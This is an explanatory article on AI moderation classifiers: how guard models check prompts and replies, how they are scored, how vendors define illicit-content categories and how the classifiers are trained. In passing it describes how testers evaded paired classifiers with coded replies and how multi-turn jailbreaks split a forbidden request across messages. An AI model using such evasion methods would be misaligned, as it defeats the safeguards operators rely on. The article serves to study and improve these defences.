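# Moderation classifiers for illicit content and the detection of multi-turn jailbreaks

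## What a moderation classifier does and how it is scored

A moderation classifier is a model that checks whether a piece of text, or sometimes an image, breaks a written policy. The policy defines violations and sorts them into categories, such as hate, self-harm or "illicit", which covers advice or instructions for committing illegal or prohibited acts. The classifier usually returns a score with its verdict, often one per category. AI companies run these classifiers on the text between people and chat models. Developers call a classifier a guard model when it is built from a language model and placed before or after the chat model.

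Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but most deployed systems also use a separate classifier, because that training sometimes fails and because a company can make the classifier stricter or looser without changing the chat model.

### One message through a deployed system

A chatbot may use an input classifier to check a user's message before the chat model sees it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a freely downloadable classifier of this kind, which works from the user's message alone. If the message breaks the policy, the exchange can end there. On Azure OpenAI, a service that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, a blocked prompt returns an error, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The business then has to decide what to tell its user.

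If the message passes, the chat model writes a reply and an output classifier checks it, because an acceptable request can still lead to a harmful reply, which an input classifier cannot catch. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about how toxic a pesticide is, where the answer drifts after several paragraphs into how to make it.

Chatbots usually show a reply while the model is still writing it, so a classifier that waits for the end is too late to keep the user from seeing it, unless the application holds the whole reply back. The guard that Lenin and colleagues built scores every token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears, which takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it monitors 64 replies at once on a single high-end chip. However, it has to judge half-finished sentences, and a refusal, a textbook overview and a set of instructions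 can all open with the same words. Microsoft's filter can also cut a reply off partway. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers developers moderation scores alongside a generated reply, but these arrive only once the reply is complete.

Some companies have merged the input and output checks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to run a separate classifier for each, and testers got past them by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. That roughly halves the rate, though two vulnerabilities are too few to estimate it precisely. The exchange classifier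 used about 50% more compute, but the team then brought compute below the original level by having a lighter classifier read everything and pass only about a tenth of the traffic to a more compute-intensive one.

OpenAI uses a similar two-step design for the most dangerous subjects. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A specially trained reasoning model then checks the reply against the policy and blocks it if the risk is high.

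When a classifier flags a reply, the application can block it, replace the rest of it with something safe, or let it through and log it for a person to read. OpenAI tells developers to treat its moderation scores as signals for their own policy and warns against using them as automatic blocks. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff read flagged conversations in context, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. The reviewers can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the account, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company will reverse its action if an appeal succeeds. On Azure, Microsoft lets authorised employees confirm or correct the classifier's decision.

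A classifier can also fail to run. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the developer can find out only from an error message inside the response.

### Live classifiers and offline judges

Researchers also use language models as judges, a task similar to output moderation. When they test a chat model or its safeguards, they collect the replies and have another language model grade whether each one refused, evaded or complied with a harmful request. The judge grades the replies afterwards and does not block any of them.

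*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's system, uses both classifiers and a grader. The classifiers guard the chat model during the test. Afterwards, a separate language model turns any disguised replies into plain English, and the grader checks them against a rubric, a list of points that a truly useful answer to the harmful question would contain. In later work by Cunningham and colleagues, a reply counts as harmful if it satisfies at least half as many points as the reply of a model with no safeguards. A live classifier has no such reference answer, since its developers do not know in advance what people will ask.

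A live classifier also has less time than a judge. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that can serve as live filters, some purpose-built and some general chat models instructed to look for harm. Nearly all the purpose-built systems answered within half a second, and nearly all the general models took longer, which is acceptable for a judge. A live classifier's mistakes interrupt a customer or let a dangerous reply out, rather than distorting a published figure as a judge's do.

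OpenAI runs some of its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra on the bare model, without the classifiers that surround it in production, and others on the model together with its safeguards. An attack that works on the bare model may still fail in ChatGPT. Waibl and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes report a classifier's accuracy on prompts from well-known test sets such as HarmBench, which measure whether a chat model refuses. These prompts have often been tuned against one particular chat model, so the classifier's score partly reflects that model.

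### Three questions behind a label

Someone asks a chatbot how to shoplift. It declines, and mentions that a food bank might help. One can put three questions to this exchange:

- Does the text concern a harmful subject? Yes, and that goes for the reply as well as the question.
- Is the user seeking forbidden help? On the face of it, yes.
- Did the model give that help? No.

If the person asking is instead a shop owner who wants to know what her staff should look out for, the same refusal is a mistake. The subject is still theft, but she isn't seeking forbidden help.

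Classifiers differ in which of these questions they answer, and a single "unsafe" label doesn't show which one it was. OpenAI's guide gives "how to shoplift" as a phrase that fits its illicit category, and it also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. A flag on the chatbot's reply is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot helped. Lenin and colleagues label the reply by its own content. They label a request for arson techniques as harmful, but they label the reply as safe if it refuses or explains how investigators study fires.

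Training a classifier to follow that rule proved hard. The first version was tested on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and got only 13.9% of the pairs right. It had learned to judge by the prompt rather than the reply. The training data allowed this because 97.8% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well without reading further. After a second round of training, on 106,043 replies built around these errors, it wrongly flagged 38% fewer harmless replies across six English test sets.

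Another approach, used in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), is to train a small classifier that gives separate labels for the safety of the prompt, the safety of the reply, whether the reply refuses, the type of harm and the style of any attack. An optional rule marks a reply as safe whenever the classifier detects a refusal. This works for the shoplifting exchange, but some replies open with a refusal and then give the instructions anyway. Replies that partly refuse and partly comply made up 7% of the first training set that Lenin and colleagues assembled. If the refusal detector relied on the opening line, the rule would mark the harmful ones as safe.

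### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to give help that its safety rules forbid, usually by disguising the request or arguing around the rules. The term covers both failed and successful attempts, but Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* that some datasets count only the successful ones.

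A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over several messages, each of which may look harmless alone. A conversation might start with how shops protect their stock and become more specific with each message, until the model has supplied in pieces what it would have refused to supply all at once. A turn here is one user message together with the model's reply. Hu and colleagues count every message as a turn, so their sixteen turns would be eight here. People can be good at these attacks, and one public collection holds 537 such conversations, all written by humans. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) concludes from attacks like these that a detector has to consider the dialogue's history, since the score of a single prompt cannot reflect an intent the user has split across several.

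The usual measure of how well jailbreaks work is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as obtaining the forbidden help. It depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try had a one in twenty chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 40% of the time. OpenAI's multi-turn test of GPT-6 Astra accounts for this by counting the model as successful at a given number of attempts only if none of them obtains unsafe help.

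### The measures

Most of the other numbers in this field are calculated from a four-cell table. In the invented example below, a classifier has read 1,000 messages, 100 of which truly violate the policy.

| | Message violates the policy | Message is harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Classifier passes it | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

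The detection rate, or recall, is the share of violating messages that the classifier flags, so flagging 80 out of 100 gives a rate of 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, so flagging 45 out of 900 gives a rate of 5%. Neither rate means much alone, since a classifier that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. Waibl and colleagues found that, on average over four sets of test prompts, the commercial product Lakera Guard detected 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests that had the form of a jailbreak.

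Two filters together may catch little more than the better one alone, because they can miss the same cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports recall for its monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of cases. In cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% on prompts, 79.8% on generated replies and 80.6% overall. Assuming "overall" means that at least one of the two checks caught the case, it would be about 95% if the checks missed cases independently. They seem to miss largely the same cases, with the prompt check adding little to the reply check. In biology, where overall recall was 94.8%, the checks complement each other better.

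Precision is the share of flagged messages that violate the policy. In the table it is 80 out of 125, or 64%. More than a third of the flags are false alarms, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%, because harmless messages outnumber violating ones nine to one. Precision falls further as violations become rarer.

Many papers combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The invented classifier has an F1 of 0.71. This score does not count the 855 harmless messages that the classifier correctly let through. Hu and colleagues report a precision of 95.9% and a recall of 92.1% for a real classifier on 14,038 conversations, which gives an F1 of 0.94.

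All of these figures hold for one threshold, the score at which the classifier flags a message. Lowering the threshold can raise the detection rate and the false-positive rate but never reduces either. Two other measures, AUROC and AUPRC, cover all possible thresholds. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen violating message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (counting ties as half), so a perfect classifier gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of violating messages, 0.10 in the table, so AUPRC values from test sets with different shares of violations are not comparable. When violations are rare, AUPRC reveals false alarms that barely change AUROC.

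Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers, either two people or a classifier and a person, agree beyond what chance would produce. If the columns of the table are one person's labels, the classifier and the person agree on 80 + 855 = 935 messages, or 93.5%. The person calls 10% of messages violating and the classifier flags 12.5%, so if both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.10 × 0.125 + 0.90 × 0.875 = 80% of messages. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or about 0.68. A classifier that never flagged anything would agree with the person on 90% of messages, but its kappa would be zero.

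## How illicit content is written into categories

All of these measures depend on someone first deciding which messages violate the policy. That decision starts with the wording of each category, which is often a sentence or two long. Companies word their categories quite differently, even for crimes that nearly everyone wants to catch.

### Subject, function, severity and intent

The simplest categories are defined by subject, such as drugs or weapons. They catch too much, because pharmacists and historians write about the same subjects as dealers and extremists. Most definitions therefore also specify whether the text gives instructions, promotes an act or only depicts it. OpenAI uses all of these criteria in the categories of its free moderation model. Its violence category covers any text that depicts death or injury, so it can include a war novel. Its illicit category requires advice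 or instruction, so it should exclude a crime novel unless the novel explains how to commit the crime.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small Russian and English classifier built with this distinction in mind. In the Russian test sets used during development, every harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one from the same field. For example, a prompt about drugs is paired with one about pharmacology, and a prompt about fascism with one about the history of fascism. A classifier that had learned only the subject would give both prompts the same label and get one wrong.

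Policies can account for severity in several ways. OpenAI gives the more serious form of some categories its own label, such as "harassment/threatening". Other policies divide each category into severity levels. A policy can also set a minimum severity. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), an early version of an industry standard, leaves out acts that ordinarily bring only a municipal fine, such as speeding or littering, and wrongs that bring only civil penalties, such as breach of contract.

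Intent is harder to write into a category, since a classifier has access only to what the user chooses to reveal. OpenAI has one category that depends on intent, which covers speakers who express that they are harming themselves or intend to. The illicit category doesn't mention intent. An answer that explains how thieves work fits the definition equally well whether the shop owner in the earlier example or a thief asked for it. An operator who wants to treat the shop owner differently has to do so outside the category, for instance by having a person review the flag.

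### OpenAI's "illicit" and "illicit/violent"

OpenAI defines illicit content as content that "gives advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts". Text that explains how to commit fraud, steal or make drugs qualifies. The definition doesn't list specific crimes, so the training data determine what else counts as illicit. Praise for a famous robbery, or a news report of one, does not qualify because it gives no advice.

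OpenAI's example, "how to shoplift", does not fit this wording well, because it asks for instructions and gives none. OpenAI evidently means the category to include requests, which a business needs if it checks users' messages before the chat model answers. But an annotator who had only the definition could reasonably exclude them.

"Illicit/violent" covers the same content when it also refers to violence or to procuring a weapon. Grouping weapon purchases with violence is a choice, since someone who asks how to get a gun without a background check may not mention violence. The category also doesn't distinguish by scale, so instructions for making a nerve agent and instructions for obtaining a banned knife get the same label.

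OpenAI introduced both categories with its omni-moderation model in September 2024. The older text-only model had neither, so it had no label for shoplifting advice. The newer model also accepts images, but OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists both illicit categories as text-only. An image sent without text scores zero for them, even if it shows a page of instructions.

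### How Llama Guard divides crime

Llama Guard 4 is a downloadable guard model from Meta. Its categories come from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. An MLCommons working group wrote a standard for testing chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of that standard, which has 12 hazard categories. Meta's list has 14 because it gives elections their own category, which MLCommons includes under specialised advice, and adds one for the abuse of code interpreters, the tools that let a chat model run programs.

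Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the page that documents the model, spreads most crime over four categories:

- Violent crimes are unlawful violence toward people or animals, such as terrorism, murder, kidnapping and child abuse.
- Non-violent crimes include threats, labour trafficking, fraud, money laundering, theft, arson, drug crimes, making unlicensed firearms and hacking.
- Sex-related crimes include sex trafficking, sexual assault, sexual harassment and prostitution.
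- Indiscriminate weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. This category concerns their creation.

Child sexual exploitation has a separate category.

All four of Meta's definitions cover responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" the act, which is wider than OpenAI's illicit category. A reply that encourages shoplifting without explaining how to do it violates Meta's policy but falls outside OpenAI's definition. Meta also offers the model for checking prompts, but every definition begins with "Responses that", so developers have to infer that a prompt violates the policy if a compliant answer to it would.

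A crime can fit more than one of these categories, so the policy needs rules for overlaps. The 2024 MLCommons version puts crimes involving violence under violent crimes, and non-violent crimes with a sexual component under sex-related crimes. It lists human trafficking and non-sexual child abuse as non-violent crimes, but Meta now treats child abuse as violent, labour trafficking as non-violent, and sex trafficking as sex-related.

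Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives a second set of definitions for the same model. This set classifies all human trafficking as a sex crime and uses "excuses" where the first uses "endorse". Its indiscriminate weapons category covers only content that enables someone to make such a weapon, while the first set also covers encouragement. Two teams that follow Llama Guard's categories could therefore label the same text differently if they used different sets of definitions.

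### Broader and finer schemes

Google's classifier has much broader categories. *ShieldGemma* (2024) defines six harm types, and the released model uses four of them: sexually explicit information, hate speech, harassment and dangerous content. None of the four is specifically about crime. The closest is dangerous content, which covers content that harms oneself or others. Google's examples are accessing or building firearms and explosives, promoting terrorism, and instructions for suicide. The label doesn't distinguish a gun buyer from a suicidal user, though an operator would want to respond to them very differently. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google's image classifier, keeps dangerous content as one of its three categories.

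*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, has a three-level taxonomy with 8 primary dimensions (seven kinds of harm and "benign"), 27 secondary categories and more than 80 fine-grained risks. Most crime falls under "real-world crime and public safety", which has separate categories for violent crime, non-violent crime, weapons, and weapons of mass destruction. This resembles the MLCommons division, except that ordinary weapons have their own category and hacking belongs to a cybersecurity dimension. The names of the two crime categories also include their function, since both end in "planning or assistance". The three levels let an operator report on crime as a whole and still see how many of the flags concerned drugs.

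Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral AI, has no fixed output categories. The operator asks a yes/no question about the text, such as whether it promotes violence, and the model returns a score. Its developers still needed categories to generate data. The paper *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets, one for training and one for testing, which were deliberately different so that the model could not do well by memorising labels. The training set puts crime into one class with 13 subdivisions, while the test set has three classes, for property crime, cybercrime and drug crime. Fifteen training categories about hate and harassment become four in the test set. At the lowest level, the training set has 73 categories and the test set has 52, and no category in one exactly matches a category in the other. Both sets came from one team and cover much the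 same harms, so developers clearly have a lot of choice in how they define categories.

Calvi and colleagues define the test categories only by type of harm and record severity separately as a tier. A text labeled "no" for one category can still describe another type of harm. In the test data, for example, a text that describes a kidnapping is labeled "no" for physical violence because kidnapping has its own category.

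### Four requests in five schemes

Suppose one user asks how to shoplift, another how to launder money, a third how to buy a gun illegally and a fourth how to forge an identity document. The table categorizes each request by the wording of the definitions. A classifier may label them differently.

| Request | OpenAI | Meta (Llama Guard 4) | *ShieldGemma* | *SingGuard* | *Shieldstral* (test categories) |
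|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | Illicit | Non-violent crimes | No clear place | Non-violent crime | Theft |
| Laundering money | Illicit | Non-violent crimes | No clear place | Non-violent crime | Corporate crime, loosely |
| Buying a gun illegally | Illicit/violent | Non-violent crimes, by analogy | Dangerous content | Weapons | Conventional weapons |
| Forging an identity document | Illicit | Non-violent crimes, by analogy | No clear place | Non-violent crime | Counterfeiting or identity deception |

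Llama Guard's scheme puts requests about theft, money laundering, buying a gun and forgery in the same category, but Meta names only the first two. Its example of a weapons crime is producing unlicensed firearms, not buying them. The 2024 MLCommons version did list the purchase of dangerous weapons, so the gun request most likely still belongs in this category. Forgery has to be included as a crime related to fraud.

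Only the gun request clearly fits a category in Google's scheme. Google's examples of dangerous content all involve physical harm, and reading the category to include theft because it harms others would bring in nearly every crime. OpenAI's category requires an illicit act, so it excludes a question about buying a hunting rifle lawfully. Google's example is "accessing" firearms, with no mention of the law, so read literally it would include that question.

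Readers unfamiliar with China's criminal code would find it hard to place forgery in Ant Group's scheme. The closest fine-grained risk under non-violent crime is "obstruction of social administration", which resembles the title of the chapter in that code that covers forged official documents.

The *Shieldstral* test categories separate all four requests, and the gun request falls under physical harm rather than crime. Calvi and colleagues wanted every text to fit exactly one of the lowest-level categories, but the forged passport request seems to fit two, and the money laundering request fits none well.

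An operator might want to send weapons requests to a human reviewer and block the other three automatically. OpenAI's and Ant Group's labels would allow that, but Llama Guard would give all four requests the same code.

### What a translation loses

To compare classifiers on one test set, researchers have to map each classifier's categories onto a shared set. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this for RabakBench, a test set in the languages of Singapore. It tests 13 systems and maps the categories of 11 of them onto six: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and "all other misconduct". The other two systems have no named categories of their own. WildGuard judges whether prompts and replies are harmful but doesn't sort them into categories of harm, and gpt-oss-safeguard was given RabakBench's categories as its policy. Some of the six categories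 have two levels. For misconduct, level 1 is behaviour that people generally find unacceptable and level 2 is illegal activity.

Several categories have no counterpart in RabakBench and are excluded from scoring. For Llama Guard, these are specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property and elections. If Llama Guard flags a text only as a privacy violation and RabakBench labels it misconduct, the flag doesn't count and Llama Guard appears to have missed the text.

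RabakBench maps both OpenAI's "illicit" and Llama Guard's "non-violent crimes" to level 2 of its misconduct category, which makes them look equivalent even though only Llama Guard's covers encouragement. It also maps OpenAI's separate category for sexual content involving minors to its general sexual category, whose milder level includes a remark about a one-night stand.

A merged label can also add a category that doesn't fit the text. RabakBench gives a question about where to buy illegal knives as an example of illegal misconduct. In OpenAI's scheme this is "illicit/violent", because it concerns procuring a weapon, and the mapping turns that label into misconduct plus physical violence. But RabakBench reserves physical violence for text that glorifies or threatens it, and the question does neither. The mapping for ShieldGemma can instead miss a category. Chua and colleagues map dangerous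 content to misconduct alone, so if the classifier correctly flags instructions for suicide, the flag counts as misconduct but not as self-harm.

The self-harm categories show a deeper mismatch. OpenAI divides them partly by function, with one label for a speaker's own intent and another for instructions. RabakBench divides them by severity, with suicidal thoughts at level 1 and self-harm that is under way or imminent at level 2. The mapping equates intent with level 1 and instructions with level 2. A message from someone who has just swallowed a lot of pills therefore belongs at level 2 in RabakBench, but the mapping puts it at level 1, because OpenAI's intent label includes people who are already harming themselves. Swapping the two levels would not have solved the problem, because messages from people who are only thinking of suicide would then have been placed at level 2.

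Chua and colleagues acknowledge that some imprecision is unavoidable. Their main results therefore count a text as flagged if the system flagged it under any category in the mapping. This removes the confusion between knives and violence, but it still ignores flags in categories omitted from the mapping and can credit a system for flagging a text for the wrong reason.

### Policy, harm and law

The categories do not follow the criminal law exactly. MLCommons' categories come closest. AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* describes their early version as focused on activities that are illegal in most jurisdictions, but that version leaves out minor offences. Meta's list also prohibits some content that is lawful in many countries, such as erotica and specialised medical or financial advice. Laws also vary by country. Buying cannabis is a crime in some countries and legal in others,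 but the standard that Ghosh and colleagues describe treats all locales in the same way.

Policies that do follow local rules are poorly suited to other places. RabakBench takes its protected traits from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines. Those traits don't include sexuality, so its labelling instructions class abuse of gay people as insults, while OpenAI and Meta both count it as hate. Ant Group's default policy has a dimension for politically sensitive content, which includes "subversive" advocacy and malicious caricature of public officials. Much of that is protected speech in many democracies, so a newspaper there could hardly use the default policy unchanged.

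The right categories also depend on the product. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* argues that no single set is correct, because the same content can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity research and harmful on a mental-health platform. Mistral is promoting a product that lets operators supply their own policy at the time of use, but its competitors' documents also suggest this. Meta declines to publish comparisons between Llama Guard 4 and rival models because, it says, the rivals typically don't follow the policy Llama Guard 4 was trained on.

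A verdict of "safe" therefore applies only to one policy. Bai and colleagues state that their model may label a risk safe if the active policy doesn't cover it. Similarly, *ShieldGemma* may be right by Google's definitions when it passes a question about money laundering, though a bank using it would probably report an error.

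## How a classifier learns the categories and turns a score into a flag

OpenAI's definition of illicit content is two sentences long. A classifier has to learn what the definition covers before it can apply it to a message, and someone has to decide how high a score must be to flag the message. Some developers train classifiers on labelled messages from real traffic. Others have a language model write the training examples from a detailed policy, and a few give a reasoning model the policy along with the text to check.

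### Learning from real traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a moderation classifier from its own traffic. The main difficulty was that harmful examples were rare. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so annotators reading at random would need about 250,000 prompts to find 100 examples. Public datasets were a poor substitute because they mostly held short posts from sites like Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's users wrote much longer prompts.

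For the rarest categories, the team had GPT-3 write the first examples from templates filled with random details, such as who was narrating and whether the text was a forum post. This gave them enough data to train a first classifier and to train the annotators. They then repeated four steps:

1. Draw a large random sample of real traffic, mask personal information, and score the sample with the latest classifier.
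2. Choose a small part of it for labelling. Some texts are random picks, some have high scores, and some have scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Have people label the chosen texts by written instructions.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

Choosing texts by their scores is a form of active learning. In a three-round experiment, the team scored 500,000 texts per round and labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the texts chosen this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. Hateful threats became 22 times as common, but still made up only about 13 in every 2,000 texts. The method can miss violations that the current classifier scores near zero, which can enter the training data only through the random picks.

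Incorrect labels were another problem. Almost every text is harmless, so an annotator who approved everything would agree with an expert nearly all the time. The auditors therefore checked ten texts per category that annotators had marked as violations and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. To find older mistakes, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. If a model's prediction differed from a text's label, the team treated the text as possibly mislabelled. They audited some of these texts, and if more than 30% of those had wrong labels, annotators relabelled every text in the possibly mislabelled group.

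The team also used synthetic data to correct specific errors. An early version scored the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, presumably because such phrases were common in the hateful training examples. The team wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people or an object, to teach the classifier that neither an insult nor the mention of a group is enough to make a text hateful. Adding 69,000 curated examples raised the AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551, but adding a large batch of unchecked synthetic text made the classifier worse.

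Labelled production traffic improved the classifier most. For self-harm, AUPRC was 0.063 with public data alone and 0.086 with the curated examples added. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from production raised it to 0.621.

The classifier was a small GPT model with its last layer replaced by eight small networks, one for each category. Each network scores the text separately, so a text can fall into several categories at once. Adding a category requires new labels and further training.

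OpenAI's current classifier, omni-moderation, has 13 categories and builds on GPT-4o. OpenAI describes training it in much the same way, using de-identified traffic, active learning, expert labels and some synthetic data. Its AUPRC is 0.950 for sexual content but 0.747 for illicit content and 0.725 for illicit/violent. Its lowest score is 0.637, for threatening harassment.

These figures come from a June 2026 document, but OpenAI ran the evaluations in September 2024, when it released the model. The evaluations used public data, so they don't show how well the classifier handles current traffic. AUPRC also depends on the share of violations in each category, which the document omits, so the gap between sexual and illicit content may partly reflect the test set. The document also doesn't give the detection rate or false-positive rate at any threshold, which a business would need to predict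 how many flags it will get.

Omni-moderation's clearest improvement over the previous model was in languages other than English, which made up only about 5% of the training data in 2022. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it did better than its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested, and it did better in Spanish and Chinese than the older model did in English.

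### Learning from a written constitution

Real traffic provides little training data for a category like chemical weapons, because violations are extremely rare and a company can't wait for them to accumulate. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic had a language model write the training data from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the constitution restricts content such as how to acquire controlled chemicals and permits content such as explanations of high-school chemistry.

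A language model without safety training writes questions for each entry on the list, then both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The developers then create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in known jailbreak styles, so that the classifier learns to recognise the content when it is disguised. They also add ordinary harmless text from contractors. If the policy changes, they can edit the list and generate new data.

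Anthropic trained its original output classifier to predict, at every token, whether the complete reply would turn out to be harmful. In use, one high score stops the reply, and a lower score later can't undo that. Training therefore had to penalise a false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply. The developers did this by gradually replacing the score at each token with the highest score so far:

prediction at token t = (1 − ω) × score at t + ω × highest score up to t

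The weight ω rose from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the highest score from the start would have made training unstable, because the classifier would have learned only from the highest-scoring token.

The harmless side of the constitution proved important. Anthropic tuned its first prototype to resist attacks with little regard for false refusals, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The team then greatly expanded the list of harmless content, added more varied training data and reset the thresholds. A later version blocked 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, and increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Some of the improvement came from covering only chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's full range of chemical, biological, radiological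 and nuclear subjects, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

*HaloGuard 1.0* applies the same idea to a general-purpose input classifier. Its constitution has 29 policies for harmful content, from violence to copyright infringement, and 17 for harmless subjects such as cooking and programming. These break down into 2,940 subcategories, and the developers generate examples for each.

The most distinctive part of the method is that every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart, which keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose. The entry for arson, for example, includes the word "accelerant" and notes that fire investigators use it too. The generator can then write an arsonist's request and an investigator's question that both contain the word, so the classifier can't rely on it. The developers also use the same disguises, such as role-play and unusual encodings,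 in both harmful and harmless prompts, so that a disguise alone doesn't decide the label.

Of the 1.26 million examples, 48% are harmless prompts close to a policy boundary, 35% are harmful prompts, and 17% are everyday requests meant to stop the classifier from flagging text that isn't near any boundary. Each harmful prompt stays in the same part of the data as its mirror and all its translations. If they were split between the training and test sets, a good test result might show only that the classifier remembered the topic.

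An early version learned to treat non-Latin scripts as a sign of harm because the developers had translated only the harmful prompts. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The released version has both harmful and harmless examples in 46 languages, but the smaller of the two released models still wrongly flags 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in a group of mostly European languages.

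The developers attribute the high false-positive rates in the two worst language groups to a small share of harmful training examples, but their own figures don't fit that explanation well. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the false-positive rate is much lower, at 22.5%. Another factor, such as translation quality or the base model's weaker grasp of the worst-affected languages, is probably also involved.

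The smaller HaloGuard model had an average F1 of 90.9 out of 100 on seven public test sets, with a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. The best competing model, almost nine times as large, averaged 87.0. Four of the test sets come with separate training portions, which the developers had used as style examples for their synthetic prompts, so HaloGuard had an advantage over guards that had never seen such material. The paper gives the larger HaloGuard model's false-positive rate as 3.5% in one table and 4.7% in another, so it is unclear whether that model raises fewer false alarms than the smaller one.

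The developers also reviewed 1,420 of the classifier's apparent errors and concluded that the test labels were wrong in just over half of them. One test set, for instance, labelled "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful. With their corrections, the smaller model's miss rate falls from 9.5% to 3.1%. But they judged the cases by HaloGuard's own constitution, so the lower figure mostly measures how well the classifier follows that constitution.

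### Reading the policy at the time of use

A business with an unusual policy may not want to train a classifier. *Llama Guard* (2023), the first version of Meta's guard model, takes its list of categories from the prompt, so the business can replace the list without retraining the model. When given OpenAI's categories, it scored 0.847 on OpenAI's test set, close to the 0.856 of OpenAI's own classifier.

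OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning model that checks text against a policy. It comes in two downloadable sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the operator puts the policy in the system message, which normally holds a chat model's standing instructions, and the text to check in the user message. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict in the format the operator asked for, from a single digit to a category with a short explanation.

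The guide recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens with four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and a few examples near the boundary. It advises against words like "usually", which don't specify the exceptions. A company that trains shop staff could write a policy that allows questions about how thieves work but not requests for help stealing. If the policy flagged too many trainees, the company could revise it the same afternoon.

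In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the two models scored 46.3% and 43.6% on an internal test, against 52.2% for a similar model that OpenAI uses internally. These scores look poor partly because each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were. If there were ten, and errors on them were independent, a model would need about 93% accuracy on each policy to score 46.3%.

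By comparison, GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model, scored 43.2%, and the model OpenAI trained further to make the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 32.5%. The extra training in applying policies therefore made a large difference.

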